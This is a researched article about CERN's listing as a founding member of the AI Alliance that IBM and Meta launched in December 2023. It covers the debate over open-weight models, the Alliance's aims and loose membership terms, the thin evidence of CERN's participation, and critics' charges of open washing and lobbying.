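# CERN as a founding member of the AI Alliance of IBM and Meta

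## How IBM and Meta launched the AI Alliance in December 2023

The AI Alliance is a coalition of companies, universities, research agencies and non-profit organisations that promotes the open development of artificial intelligence (AI). IBM, the American computing company, and Meta, the owner of Facebook, launched it on 5 December 2023. The launch announcement on the AI Alliance's website lists 57 organisations, including IBM, Meta and CERN, the European Organization for Nuclear Research.

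CERN is an intergovernmental laboratory for particle physics near Geneva, where it operates the Large Hadron Collider. Twelve European states signed its convention in 1953. CERN's *Our Member States* now lists 25 member states, two of which, Estonia and Slovenia, joined after the Alliance's launch. The member states pay for the laboratory, and the 2026 contributions CERN lists total about 1.23 billion Swiss francs, a fifth of it from Germany. They also control the laboratory through the CERN Council. According to CERN's *Our Governance*, each state has two delegates and one vote on the Council, which adopts the budget and appoints the Director-General.

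### Weights, licences and the word "open"

The Alliance took a side in an argument over how much of an AI system its developer should release to the public. Training a model such as the one behind ChatGPT involves adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, until the model's answers are good. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on their own computers and adapt it to a new purpose. A developer can keep the weights on its own servers and let customers send in questions, as OpenAI did with GPT-4, or it can post the weights for download. A model with downloadable weights is called open-weight, whether or not the developer also publishes the training data and code.

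Open source is an older and stricter idea. For decades, programmers have published software under licences that let anyone examine, change and reuse the code. The Open Source Initiative, a non-profit, maintains the usual definition of such licences. In October 2024 it also defined open-source AI, as systems that anyone may use for any purpose, study, modify and share. When IBM and Meta launched the Alliance ten months earlier, "open source" had no settled meaning for AI.

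Llama 2, the language model that Meta released in July 2023, was open-weight but not open source by the Open Source Initiative's standard. Developers could download the weights and build products on them, but companies with 700 million or more monthly users had to request a licence from Meta. This threshold seemed to shut out a few of Meta's competitors in social media (Fortune, 2023). Meta called the model open source, but the Initiative objected in *Meta’s LLaMa license is not Open Source* that an open-source licence may not discriminate against persons, groups or fields of activity. Meta's terms singled out the largest companies, and an attached policy prohibited certain uses.

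*Champion for Openness*, an article on the launch from the education company DeepLearning.AI, places AI models on a scale from closed to open. GPT-4 and Google's Gemini are at the closed end, followed by Llama 2, then models under standard open-source licences such as Apache and MIT, and then releases that include the code for training the model from scratch.

### The dispute over open models in 2023

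By late 2023, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were withholding the weights of their leading models, while Meta published its own and IBM argued for openness. According to *IBM, Meta, and more than 50 others launch alliance* (Weiss, 2023), the companies with closed models cited competition and safety as their reasons.

Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, had acknowledged both reasons in April 2023. In *Meta and IBM face off against Google and Microsoft*, O'Brien (2023) reported that Sutskever said near-term commercial incentives worked against open source. He also had a longer-term worry about systems too powerful to release, such as an AI that had learned to start its own biological laboratory. Other critics were concerned about existing models. David Evan Harris, a scholar at the University of California, Berkeley, warned of disinformation campaigns during elections.

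The safety case against releasing a model's weights is that release is very hard to undo. A developer that runs a model on its own machines can cut off users who misuse it and fix faults. Once copies of the weights are on the internet, the developer can do neither, and other people can train the safeguards out of the model. US President Joe Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI named this removal of safeguards as a risk of widely available weights, but also recognised substantial benefits to innovation. It gave the Commerce Secretary until July 2024 to recommend a policy.

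Supporters of open release also argued for it on safety grounds, saying that outsiders can find and correct dangers in a system they can inspect. This argument is more convincing for a fully open release than for weights alone, since people who cannot see the training data can test what a model does but will often struggle to find out why. Supporters also made an argument about power. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, wrote that AI systems would become the store of all human knowledge and culture, so everyone should be able to contribute to them.

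The two camps traded accusations, partly about lawmaking. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Microsoft already had an industry group, the Frontier Model Forum. LeCun accused OpenAI, Google and Anthropic of "massive corporate lobbying" for rules that would favour their own models. Chris Padilla, IBM's head of government affairs, saw the warnings about open source as an attempt at regulatory capture, in which companies bend regulation to their own advantage.

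The most urgent of the pending rules was the European Union's AI Act. Citing a Reuters report, Lazzaro (2023) wrote in *Meta and IBM’s new AI Alliance wants to redefine the ‘open’ debate* that final talks were due on 6 December, the day after the launch, and that the main obstacle was how to regulate foundation models. These are the large general-purpose models on which developers build services such as ChatGPT. According to O'Brien, negotiators were still debating an exemption for certain "free and open-source AI components". A company's duties under the law could therefore depend on whether its models counted as open source, which gave developers on both sides a reason to organise.

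ETCentric's *IBM and Meta Debut AI Alliance for Safe Artificial Intelligence* summarises an interview in VentureBeat in which Sriram Raghavan, IBM's vice-president for AI research, called the timing of the launch a coincidence. He said that discussions about the group had begun over the summer, in response to a shift towards closed development and to debates about AI risk that might stifle innovation.

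### The launch announcement

IBM and Meta gave the Alliance six objectives:

1. Develop benchmarks, evaluation standards and tools for responsible AI, including a catalogue of vetted tools for safety, security and trust.
2. Advance open foundation models, among them multilingual models, models that handle several kinds of data, and models for science.
3. Strengthen the market for AI accelerators, the specialised chips that train and run models, by improving the software they need.
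4. Support AI skills and exploratory research, with help from universities.
5. Produce educational material for the public and for policymakers on the benefits and risks of AI and on "precision regulation", IBM's phrase for rules aimed at particular uses of AI.
6. Start initiatives and hold events that encourage safe, open development.

The founders set no budget, deadline or measure of success for any of the six objectives. They planned to "start or enhance" projects, so a member's existing work could qualify. The objectives also did not require members to release their own models. Nick Clegg, Meta's president of global affairs, wrote that the exchange of tools and knowledge would help everyone make progress "whether models are shared openly or not".

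The 57 organisations on the founding list fall into four rough groups.

| Kind of organisation | Number | Names |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 25 | Aitomatic, AMD, Anyscale, Cerebras, Dell, Fenrir, FPT Software, Hugging Face, IBM, Intel, LangChain, LlamaIndex, Meta, OpenTeams, Oracle, Quansight, Red Hat, Roadzen, Sakana AI, SB Intuitions, ServiceNow, Silo AI, Sony, Stability AI, Together AI |
| Universities and university-based institutes | 20 | Cornell, Dartmouth, EPFL, ETH Zurich, Hebrew University, Imperial College London, IIT Bombay, INSAIT, Keio, Mass Open Cloud Alliance, Mohamed bin Zayed University of AI, New York University, Notre Dame, Rensselaer, TU Munich, UC Berkeley, Illinois Urbana-Champaign, Texas at Austin, Tokyo, Yale |
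| Government and intergovernmental research bodies | 5 | A*STAR (Singapore), CERN, the International Centre for Theoretical Physics, NASA, the US National Science Foundation |
| Non-profit and other organisations | 7 | Cleveland Clinic, Fast.ai, Linux Foundation, MLCommons, NumFOCUS, Partnership on AI, Simons Foundation |

Companies are the largest group on the list, but not a majority. They range from chipmakers (AMD, Intel, Cerebras) to young firms that publish models or tools for using them, and they include Red Hat, a subsidiary of IBM. CERN appears in both the announcement's headline and the list. IBM (2023) also included CERN in the version its Hong Kong newsroom dated 15 December.

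It is not entirely clear whether all 57 organisations were "founding members". The announcement's headline uses the phrase "Founding Members and Collaborators", but the list itself is introduced as "partners and collaborators", and IBM and Meta did not specify which organisations were founding members. Reporters did not make the distinction either. Lazzaro called CERN a founding member, and the DeepLearning.AI article counted 57 founding members. Several organisations, such as Imperial College London and the Cleveland Clinic, called themselves founding members in the more than forty statements that accompany the announcement, but CERN did not contribute a statement.

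A few of those statements included specific plans. The National Science Foundation planned to offer the Alliance's tools to American researchers through a pilot programme for shared AI resources. The Linux Foundation, which hosts many open-source software projects, proposed to be a neutral host for parts of the work. Red Hat said it would make two of its software platforms available to members, according to SiliconANGLE's *IBM, Meta and others team up with academia and advocacy groups* (2023). Most of the rest expressed general support.

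SiliconANGLE pointed out that OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business and the chipmaker Nvidia were missing from the list of founding members. Anthropic was also absent. In Fierce Network's *Meta and IBM's new AI Alliance poised to square up*, IDC analyst Ritu Jyoti attributed the gaps to the Alliance's purpose, which was to give customers alternatives to the dominant cloud services and chips. That does not explain the absence of the makers of Mistral and GPT Neo, open-model developers that had released models under more permissive licences than Llama 2's.

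### How the Alliance was to work

IBM and Meta said that member-driven working groups would take up the topics in the six objectives, and that a governing board and a technical oversight committee would advance the projects and set common standards and guidelines for them. None of these bodies existed on launch day. Anthony Annunziata, IBM's director of AI open innovation, told Shein for *Global AI Alliance Aims to Accelerate Responsible and Transparent AI Innovation* (2023) that the working groups would form in the coming months and that the members would create the board and the committee.

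Darío Gil, the head of IBM's research division, also acknowledged that the Alliance was at an early stage. He told Weiss that the effort so far had gone into recruiting organisations and agreeing on objectives, and that the details of governance, possibly including a separate non-profit organisation, were still to come. The Alliance later set up such an organisation.

Raghavan told Lazzaro that members would start projects and run them independently, and that other members could join whichever they liked. An organisation could therefore be on the founding list without taking part in any project, so being listed is weak evidence that it did any work.

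The Alliance also had not defined "open", the word at the centre of its mission. Asked what it meant, Raghavan declined to state the group's view and said a working group would form one. Raghavan said that there were degrees of openness, and that the Alliance might develop a framework to classify releases by level and settle which parts of a system must always be open. Lazzaro reported that this was the group's first priority.

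At the launch, Raghavan spoke of millions of students and of research and development capacity in the tens of billions of dollars. Campus Technology's *IBM and Meta Launch Global AI Alliance with Dozens of Partners* reported that the Alliance's home page listed $80 billion in research and development, 400,000 students and 100,000 staff. The two student counts are far apart, and all these figures measure the combined size of the organisations involved, not resources promised to the Alliance. Gil did mention a commitment of about $100 million over five years for AI research at universities, but that was IBM's own spending.

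### What joining required

The questions and answers in the AI Alliance's *Open innovation in AI is essential* contain the fullest membership terms from this period. At least part of that page dates from the launch, because Serious Insights (2023), an analyst's website, quoted from it in an article on the event. To join, an organisation had to agree with the Alliance's values and mission, commit to undertaking "significant projects" in line with that mission, contribute to the diversity of perspectives, and be active and have a reputation among people who build, advocate or teach AI. Members also committed to pool computing power, data, tools and talent; to help students, developers and scientists adopt open technologies; and to argue for open innovation before policymakers, regulators and the public.

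On paper, then, membership included political advocacy. The Alliance promised "flexible levels" of contribution, and neither the announcement nor the questions and answers mention a fee, a minimum number of staff or a penalty for not contributing. The Alliance has since published terms under which its non-profit community is free to join and asks members for time, talent or assets, but these terms apply to a later structure and do not establish what the founders asked for in 2023.

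Dartmouth College's experience suggests that the AI Alliance launched before its terms of membership were settled. An IBM employee who had been a researcher at Dartmouth contacted an engineering professor there with the invitation, and the college's administration reviewed and accepted it. In January 2024, when Dartmouth was already a founding member, its provost, David Kotz, told *The Dartmouth* that the early work consisted of formalising the partnership, and that the rights and responsibilities of each member were among the questions still open (*Administrators, professors discuss Dartmouth's entry into AI Alliance*, 2024).

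## CERN's reasons for joining and its part in the Alliance

CERN appears never to have publicly explained why it joined the AI Alliance. Unlike most organisations on the founding list, it gave no statement for the launch announcement.

CERN's lack of a statement to the AI Alliance proves little by itself. Seven other organisations gave none either: Fenrir, Hugging Face, LangChain, Oracle, Sakana AI, SB Intuitions and Silo AI. Hugging Face runs the best-known online library of open models, so it can hardly have been indifferent to the cause. But all seven are companies, and the other four government and intergovernmental research bodies on the list, among them NASA and the International Centre for Theoretical Physics (ICTP), each supplied a quotation from a senior official.

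IBM and Meta did not specify which organisations were founding members, so CERN's description as one also relies on statements by other organisations. ICTP's *Global AI Initiative*, an article about ICTP joining the Alliance, lists CERN among the founding members. SISSA, a research school in Trieste that joined later, called CERN a member. Both institutes were describing a group they had just joined, probably using the Alliance's own material, so neither account independently confirms CERN's status.

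Even so, CERN probably agreed to appear on the list. IBM and Meta would have taken a needless risk by using the name of an intergovernmental laboratory without permission, and CERN does not seem to have objected. It is not known what CERN agreed to do or who at the laboratory agreed to it.

A 2025 CERN news article on the laboratory's plans for an AI strategy does not mention the Alliance, although it traces CERN's work in the field back to 1987 and describes a chance to shape "open, ethical AI". *Artificial Intelligence*, CERN's main page on the subject, does not mention the Alliance either, although it opens with a commitment to open and collaborative technology.

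### Why CERN may have joined

Any account of CERN's motives is therefore an inference from what the laboratory does elsewhere, and the best place to start is its record of giving away its own work. Tim Berners-Lee invented the World Wide Web at CERN so that scientists at different institutes could share information automatically, according to Digital Watch's *European Organization for Nuclear Research*. In 1993 CERN put the Web software in the public domain, so anyone could build on it without paying or asking permission.

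CERN has since applied the same approach to other kinds of work. Its open data portal offers collision data from the Large Hadron Collider and software for analysing them. It runs Zenodo, a free repository where researchers in any field can deposit papers, datasets and code. It also wrote the CERN Open Hardware Licence, first published in 2011, which does roughly for hardware designs what open-source licences do for software.

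CERN's history makes it likely that the laboratory agreed with the Alliance's stated aims of "open innovation and open science in AI". That only partly explains why it joined, since CERN had already published its work openly for thirty years without an alliance. Its own standard of openness was also stricter than Meta's, because it put the Web software in the public domain with no limit on the size of the companies that could use it, whereas Llama 2 had such a limit. CERN's history therefore does not show whether it approved of how the founders released their models.

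CERN also had a practical interest in AI. It is upgrading its collider to produce many more collisions, a project called the High-Luminosity Large Hadron Collider. CERN openlab's *Annual Report 2023* projected that the upgraded machine would start in 2029 and need about ten times the computing capacity that CERN then had. Data storage would cost several times more than a constant budget could cover. The report projected a substantial shortage even with better technology.

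AI could help close that gap. Deep learning, the technique behind most current AI, can identify particles, pick out interesting collisions and simulate how a detector responds. In January 2024, a month after the Alliance's launch, CERN and two of its large experiments, ATLAS and CMS, began a five-year project called Next Generation Triggers. A trigger is a system that selects which collisions to record as they happen and discards the rest. Its researchers are using AI, among other methods, to make that selection more efficient, so that rare events are less likely to be lost.

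Most of this work calls for specialised models that physicists train on their own data, and CERN did not have to join the Alliance to build them. Language models are closer to what the Alliance promised. Alberto Di Meglio, then head of innovation in CERN's IT department, reported in a September 2024 talk, *Artificial Intelligence at CERN and how the IT Department supports it*, that 26 projects and small trials at CERN used or developed language models and other generative AI. Their tasks included searching documents, supporting users and writing code. With open-weight models, CERN could run such tools on its own computers and keep internal documents away from outside companies. That would be a good reason to support open models, though CERN has not given it as a reason for joining.

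CERN's ties to industry may matter more than its ideals or its data. Through CERN openlab, founded in 2001, computing companies and research centres develop and test technology with CERN's researchers. The companies get a demanding place to try out their products, and CERN gets access to new technology and industry money for training students. IBM, Intel and Oracle, all on the Alliance's founding list, have been openlab partners.

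In one project from 2023, staff from CERN and Oracle copied essential databases to Oracle's cloud in Frankfurt so that CERN could recover them if it lost a data centre. In another, they built a tool to predict which programs would break after an upgrade of Kubernetes, the software that manages them across many machines. A third project evaluated IBM's Power processors for deep learning. CERN openlab names a coordinator and a technical team for each of its Oracle projects, and reports on progress and next steps.

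Joining a technology group with IBM, Intel and Oracle was therefore not unusual for CERN. The invitation might have come through CERN's openlab contacts at IBM, as Dartmouth's came through an IBM employee who had once worked at Dartmouth, but no public evidence shows this.

The Alliance's early terms were loose, so joining also seems to have required little of CERN. General sympathy with open science and a wish to stay in touch with industry could have been reason enough. For the same reason, the decision to join is not strong evidence of commitment.

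ICTP is the most useful comparison because it is also an international physics institution and did give its reasons for joining. Its director, Atish Dabholkar, spoke of a shared commitment to exploring new science and making knowledge open. He wanted ICTP's network of scientists to have access to new AI, training and governance wherever they lived. Sandro Scandolo, who coordinates ICTP's research partnerships, added that the gap between richer and poorer countries in developing open AI had to shrink.

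ICTP also said it planned to share knowledge and resources with developing countries. It listed events for 2024, including a school on applied machine learning and a workshop on running machine learning on low-power devices, which suit regions without access to large computers. ICTP regularly runs schools and workshops, so membership may not have changed its plans much, but readers can at least check whether these events took place.

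Only part of this reasoning applies to CERN. Both institutions are committed to open knowledge, but training scientists from developing countries is central to ICTP's mission, whereas CERN mainly runs accelerators and experiments for particle physics. Prestige may also have mattered more to the Trieste institutes. ICTP described the founding members as "elite", and SISSA's director, Andrea Romanino, saw membership as a way to strengthen the school's position in data science and AI. CERN was already one of the best-known laboratories in the world and had less prestige to gain from joining.

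### Traces of CERN's participation

The clearest reference to the Alliance from inside CERN is one line on a slide in Di Meglio's 2024 talk. The slide, about collaborations and knowledge sharing, lists the AI Alliance under "International initiatives", along with CLAIRE and ELLIS, two European networks of AI researchers; the World Economic Forum's AI Governance Alliance; and AI for Good, a programme of the United Nations' telecommunications agency. Di Meglio described no project with the Alliance, and he did not say on the slide that CERN was a member of any of these initiatives. The listing does show that he, a senior member of CERN's IT department, thought the Alliance relevant nine months after its launch.

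The same slide ends with the question "CERN for AI?", which refers to a separate idea, that governments should create a new public institution for AI research modelled on CERN. Hoos and Irgens write in *The European Commission is playing with words* that thousands of European AI researchers and technologists have called for one for nearly ten years. They point to CERN's founding as the example to follow and argue that the Commission's own initiatives fall far short. The phrase has no fixed meaning. GCSP, a security-policy foundation in Geneva, held a debate on whether the goal should be a central facility, a distributed network or a shared funding scheme, and CFG, a Brussels think tank, developed a full proposal in *Building CERN for AI*. CERN's membership in the Alliance did not create a public laboratory, and a "CERN for AI" would not have to involve CERN.

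CERN's membership may have left few traces partly because its own work on AI was scattered in 2023. Di Meglio's slide mentions a workshop that December, the month the Alliance launched, where participants discussed how to build a "critical mass" in AI at CERN. The laboratory did not set up a steering committee to write an organisation-wide AI strategy until April 2025. One department could therefore have accepted the invitation in 2023 without committing the others to any work, though this is speculation.

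In its *Strategic Framework for Artificial Intelligence at CERN*, which covers 2026 to 2030, CERN later acknowledged that separate efforts across the laboratory had risked duplication and made its contributions to outside initiatives less coherent and less visible. It cited RAISE, the Resource for AI Science in Europe, as an example. According to Agence Europe's *European Commission launches ‘RAISE’ to promote use of artificial intelligence in science*, this "virtual institute" began as a pilot in November 2025 and is to bring together the resources scientists need to develop and use AI.

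The strategy has much in common with the Alliance's aims, though it does not mention the Alliance. CERN commits to favouring open science and publishing software and datasets as open source, while protecting critical assets and data. It also plans to use outside technology where that is good enough, and to build its own only where its work has special requirements.

Instead, CERN focuses mainly on Europe. One of the strategy's five objectives is to make CERN a credible partner in European AI for science. CERN also promises to favour partnerships that bring a return to its member states and strengthen their competitiveness and technological "sovereignty", a term European politicians often use for depending less on foreign suppliers. These aims do not rule out work with IBM or Meta, but a coalition led by two American companies is not an obvious way to pursue them. The omission should not be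 given too much weight, since CERN names few outside partners of any kind in the strategy.

CERN is also unlikely to have forgotten the Alliance, because Di Meglio, who put it on his slide in 2024, now coordinates the group that keeps the strategy up to date. According to CERN's *AI Programme Committee*, this group also supports the laboratory's dealings on AI with the European Commission, funders and industry, and one of its members is responsible for partnerships. The Alliance does not appear on the committee's page or in CERN's *AI Activities*, though the latter lists only two efforts, Next Generation Triggers and a working group on machine learning for the collider's experiments. Most likely, the Alliance was of little importance to CERN's work on AI by 2026.

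CERN was still interested in AI companies in 2026. *Towards a CERN AI Strategy*, a set of slides from that year by Maurizio Pierini, a CERN physicist who sits on the programme committee, reports that CERN's AI planners had requested about 8 million Swiss francs a year for five years and hoped to receive around half. The office of CERN's chief information officer was looking for outside funds and for collaborations with "major AI players", and hoped to use CERN's "brand attractiveness" to get them. If CERN's managers thought the same way in 2023, they would have welcomed an invitation from IBM and Meta. However, Pierini was writing more than two years later and did not name the Alliance.

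In early 2024 the AI Alliance formed its first two working groups, one on tools for AI safety and one on policy advocacy, but it did not name the participants in its announcement, so it is unclear whether CERN joined either. The policy group was meant to speak to policymakers on behalf of people who rely on open-source AI. That would have been an awkward role for CERN, which in its strategy stresses its reputation as a neutral scientific organisation.

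Education would have suited CERN better, since it trains many students. The co-leads listed in the AI Alliance's *Skills & Education Working Group* all come from IBM and Meta, although CERN staff could have been ordinary members. The Alliance also announced a steering committee of 20 organisations to guide its projects, without naming them, so CERN could be one. Nobody from CERN is among the board members and staff listed in the AI Alliance's *Leadership*.

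Events close to CERN are a fairer test of its participation, because attending them would have taken little effort. In 2025 the Alliance supported an evening of talks in Lausanne, about 60 kilometres from CERN. The programme on Meetup lists Scandolo of ICTP in Trieste, who spoke on open knowledge sharing in science, and a researcher from IBM's laboratory in Zurich, but no speaker from CERN.

A larger meeting followed in Zurich on 5 June 2025. In the AI Alliance's *Harnessing open-source AI for Europe’s digital future*, the organisers counted more than 30 participants from 17 Alliance members, governments and international organisations. CERN may have been among them. Participants met under the Chatham House Rule, which lets them repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it or who was there. Kijewski, McBride and colleagues (2025) therefore reported the discussion in *Responsible and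 Strategic Open Source AI Innovation in Europe and Beyond* without attributing views to individuals.

Whether CERN is still a member is also unclear. SISSA's notice dates from when the Alliance had just over 120 organisations, and the Alliance now has more than 200. Neither CERN nor the Alliance appears to have announced a departure. The founding list is still online, but it shows only the members as of December 2023. Since then the Alliance has divided its work between two non-profits, a research and education community and an industry association, and CERN has not said whether it belongs to either.

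## The criticism that the Alliance served IBM and Meta

On the day the AI Alliance launched, Lazzaro asked in Fortune whether its efforts might "further benefit incumbents". Other critics questioned the founders' commercial motives, their use of the word "open" and their influence on AI law. Most of them wrote about Meta and IBM, not CERN, and some of the most damaging criticism predated the Alliance.

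### Commercial gain

IBM and Meta stood to gain if open models did well. A company such as OpenAI charges for access to models that customers cannot get elsewhere. If a competitor gives away a model nearly as good, customers can switch, so the seller has to cut its prices or keep its own model much better. Interconnects' *Llama 2*, a review of Meta's model, called the release a "huge blow" to closed providers because most companies could adapt Llama 2 more freely and at much lower cost.

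Meta earns most of its money from advertising, so it could give models away without undercutting its main business. IBM sells AI to other companies, partly through watsonx, a platform on which they can build their own systems. Free models make such a platform more useful. Greve (2024) pointed out in *Openness Hype and Open Washing* that IBM advertised watsonx as open, but customers had to pay for its full capabilities.

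The founders barely hid that they had competitors in mind. Weiss described the Alliance as an apparent attempt to challenge OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and Amazon. IBM's Darío Gil complained to him that a "very small number of institutions" had dominated the past year's discussion of AI, and answered "You know who" when asked which ones.

Widder, Whittaker and West (2023) made the most detailed case about commercial motives in *Open (For Business)*, which they finished in August, almost four months before the launch. They argued that large technology companies have often supported open projects to weaken a competitor or control a standard. One of their examples was IBM's $1 billion investment in the open-source operating system Linux in 1999, which they saw largely as a move against Microsoft.

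Another was PyTorch, Meta's free software for building AI models. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told investors in 2023 that PyTorch had become the industry standard and that this helped Meta because outside developers' work fitted easily into its own systems. Llama had a similar effect. Meta first offered the model only to approved researchers, but someone posted a copy online about a week later and developers began to build on it. In a leaked memo, a Google engineer called Meta the "one clear winner" because it could use these developers' improvements in its own products without paying for them.

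The evidence for a commercial motive is therefore good, but it does not show that the founders' case for openness was wrong or that only they benefited. IBM may have backed Linux to hurt Microsoft, yet anyone could use the result, including IBM's competitors. Widder and colleagues did not deny such benefits. They objected that a few large companies collected most of the gains.

Researchers and independent developers also benefit from open weights, even under a restrictive licence. *Open AI in the Wild* (2026), a study of a Reddit forum for users of open models, found that members knew what many "open" releases left out, such as training data, but cared more about whether a model was useful and under their control. People who choose to spend time on such a forum are likely to value these models, so the study is better evidence that open weights are useful than that they make the market fairer.

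Widder and colleagues were much more sceptical about competition. They compared products built on a large company's model to "barnacles on the hull of Big Tech", because their makers usually have to rent computing power from a large company and cannot train the underlying model themselves. A university or laboratory with its own computers has less need to rent computing power, but it still depends on someone else to pay for the next model.

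### The meaning of "open"

Lazzaro's sharpest criticism was that Meta, whose best-known model did not meet the accepted standard for open source, was now leading a group that planned to define "open", possibly by sorting releases into levels. To Lazzaro, it looked as though Meta wanted to change the ideals of open source instead of living up to them.

Meta had described Llama 2 as "open source, available for free and for commercial use", according to Open Future's *The Mirage of Open-Source AI* (2023). Nearly everyone could use it commercially, but critics disputed the term "open source" because the licence restricted very large companies and prohibited certain uses.

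The limit affected only a handful of companies, but the Open Source Initiative argued that open source means sharing with everyone, and that users should be able to decide how to use a technology without consulting its maker. It also objected to Meta's ban on certain uses, because nobody can predict which uses will turn out to be valuable. The Linux kernel, for instance, ended up in medical devices and rockets. Meta's policy prohibited uses involving controlled substances and critical infrastructure, some of which might benefit society. The Initiative wanted Meta to stop calling the result open source, though it did not dispute Meta's wish to protect itself from competitors.

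The most quoted criticism of Meta's claim is Lazzaro's report that researchers had called it "contested, shallow, and borderline dishonest". Widder and colleagues used those words when explaining which systems their paper would cover. They said they would include even claims of openness that fit that description, and gave Meta's claim about Llama 2 as an example. Lazzaro's account is fair, but the phrase described a whole class of claims, and the evidence Widder and colleagues offered against Meta at that point was the Open Source Initiative's objection, not a new analysis of the licence.

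Critics call this practice open washing, which means presenting a product as open while withholding what openness would require. Open washing is hard to judge without a detailed standard, because a developer can release some parts of an AI system and withhold others. *Opening up ChatGPT* (2023), by Liesenfeld, Lopez and Dingemanse, assessed projects separately on code, training data, weights, licence, documentation and other features. It found that few projects shared the data used to teach a model to follow instructions, and that many labelled "open source" had built on undocumented data.

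Greve applied the idea of open washing to the Alliance's founders in her master's research paper at McMaster University in Canada. She collected public documents from 2022 to 2024, ten each from Meta, IBM and OpenAI, and examined how the companies wrote about openness, safety and the future. She used critical discourse analysis, which involves reading texts closely for the assumptions and interests behind their language.

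Greve found that Meta described almost everything as "open" in its documents, from source code to communities to the company's culture. Meta also promised that open models would benefit everyone, although using them takes expertise that most people lack. IBM wrote mostly about open source and open innovation, and presented itself as their natural leader. One IBM article called the company's contribution to open source "unrivaled in the industry". Greve concluded that both companies used openness to promote their products and that their language appeared to be open washing.

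Her conclusion is better supported for Meta than for IBM. For Meta she could cite a 2024 study by Liesenfeld and Dingemanse, who compared more than 45 AI systems and placed the Llama models among the least open. She had no such ranking for IBM's watsonx, and her main evidence was that customers had to pay for it. But as she acknowledged, open-source software does not have to be free of charge.

The choice of documents also limits the study's conclusions. Greve favoured texts from Meta and IBM that discussed openness at length, but chose OpenAI's for their references to safety, responsibility and ethics, so her selection produced some of the contrast between the companies. She also noted that her study was not suited to judging how the companies put openness into practice. The study is good evidence of how Meta and IBM marketed themselves, but weaker evidence of why they founded the Alliance.

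Grading openness by level is not suspicious in itself. Liesenfeld and his co-authors did it too, and the Open Source Initiative agreed in 2023 that AI needed a new shared definition. A scale could even have exposed Llama 2's shortcomings by ranking it below fully open models. The danger was that a company with a product on the scale would help decide how low a model could rank and still be called "open".

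Meta's Nick Clegg had offered a different defence at the launch, that the Alliance's work would help "whether models are shared openly or not". In Axios' *Open source AI fights back* (2023), he said that Meta's priority was more open research collaboration, even if that did not lead to more open models. This is a reasonable defence of much of the Alliance's planned work, since a good safety test is useful whatever the model's licence. But it committed Meta to very little, because the company could close its future models and still say it was keeping to the Alliance's purpose.

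### Influence on regulation

The Alliance openly sought to influence policy, and its membership terms included arguing for open innovation before policymakers and regulators. Critics were concerned about whose policy it would promote. On the day of the launch, Joshua New of the IBM Policy Lab published a post that combined news of the Alliance with IBM's own recommendations to governments, which included regulating particular risks and rejecting policies that "would sacrifice openness". Futurum Group's *The Push for Open Systems* observed that much of IBM's language appeared in the Alliance's goals.

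Companies could gain from an exemption for open models in the European Union's AI Act, which could spare developers from having to assess risks and document their systems. Widder and colleagues described how companies and trade groups had argued that the law would hurt open-source development. These included Google, Microsoft's subsidiary GitHub, and the Business Software Alliance, a lobby group whose members included IBM and Oracle.

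Widder and colleagues found this position hard to reconcile with the claim that open models are safer because outsiders can inspect them, since inspectors need much the same documentation that the law would have required. They also cited the computer scientist Zeerak Talat, who warned that an exemption could hurt small companies. If the maker of a large model is exempt, the legal duties may fall on the small company that adapts it.

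Greve suggested that the Alliance might be a form of self-regulation, meant to deflect criticism and make outside rules seem less necessary. She offered this as an interpretation and left later researchers to find out whether talk of openness deters regulators.

As its critics predicted, the Alliance became a lobbying organisation. According to *New York’s landmark AI safety bill was defanged*, it opposed AI safety bills in New York and California as well as President Biden's executive order on AI. This does not show that its arguments against those measures were bad.

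The Alliance's opponents were lobbying too. O'Brien reported that technology leaders on both sides were working hard to get rules in their favour, and OpenAI's position was at least as convenient for it as IBM's was for IBM. Widder and colleagues noted that in May 2023 OpenAI opposed burdensome licences and audits for current models but supported them for much more capable ones, which a challenger might have built. In a later paper, *Why open AI systems are actually closed and why this matters*, the same three researchers wrote that powerful actors were using claims both for and against open AI to shape policy. Self-interest is therefore a reason to check each side's arguments carefully, but it does not help much in choosing between them.

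Support for open models has also spread beyond the founders. Miller (2026) reported in *Nvidia, Microsoft urge US to avoid broad restrictions on open AI models* that Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia joined more than 20 technology companies in July 2026 in urging American policymakers not to restrict open-weight models broadly. Neither Microsoft nor Nvidia was a founding member of the Alliance. A policy that suits so many companies does not serve only IBM and Meta, although it may still serve the industry's own interests.

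### The credibility of public members

CERN is relevant to the criticism mainly because its membership, along with that of NASA and twenty universities and university institutes, made the Alliance look more like a project in the public interest. If IBM and Meta had launched it with only chipmakers and start-ups, it would have looked like a trade association.

Press coverage suggests that these names had an effect. Axios listed CERN, NASA and the Cleveland Clinic as "big name" participants from outside Silicon Valley. Lazzaro raised her worry about incumbents, but then wrote that the membership gave "some sense of balance", since CERN, other public bodies and many universities had joined alongside Meta.

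Wai Chee Dimock, a literary scholar who taught at Yale before moving to Harvard's Center for the Environment, reacted similarly in the Scientific American opinion piece *An Alliance Calling For More Open AI Should Heed Their Own Call*. She named CERN as part of a line-up she called "impressive", and thought such varied institutions could start a public conversation about what kinds of AI to build and how open to make them.

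Dimock was much harsher on the founders. She cited a lawsuit that former Meta content moderators in Kenya had brought over pay and conditions, Meta's more than 21,000 job cuts since November 2022, and IBM's hiring freeze for office jobs that it expected AI to take over. Within a day of the launch, Meta had also announced an image generator trained on 1.1 billion Facebook and Instagram photos. She warned that openness could come to mean the open exploitation of users' privacy and property.

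Most of this concerns how Meta and IBM treated workers and users, so it is weak evidence about the Alliance's purpose. It is more relevant to whether the two companies deserved the trust they gained from their partners' names. Dimock still thought they might have a point in distancing themselves from the secrecy of OpenAI, Microsoft and Google.

None of these critics faulted CERN for joining. Greve mentioned "science organizations" among the members but did not discuss CERN, and Widder and colleagues and the Open Source Initiative wrote before the Alliance existed. The argument that CERN lent the founders credibility is therefore mostly an inference from the coverage, but it is plausible because two writers who distrusted Meta counted CERN's presence in the Alliance's favour.

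The obvious reply to this criticism is that the public members had their own reasons to want open tools. Of the 57 organisations on the founding list, 32 were not companies, and most of those do not sell AI. With so many such members, the Alliance could have been hard for IBM and Meta to steer.

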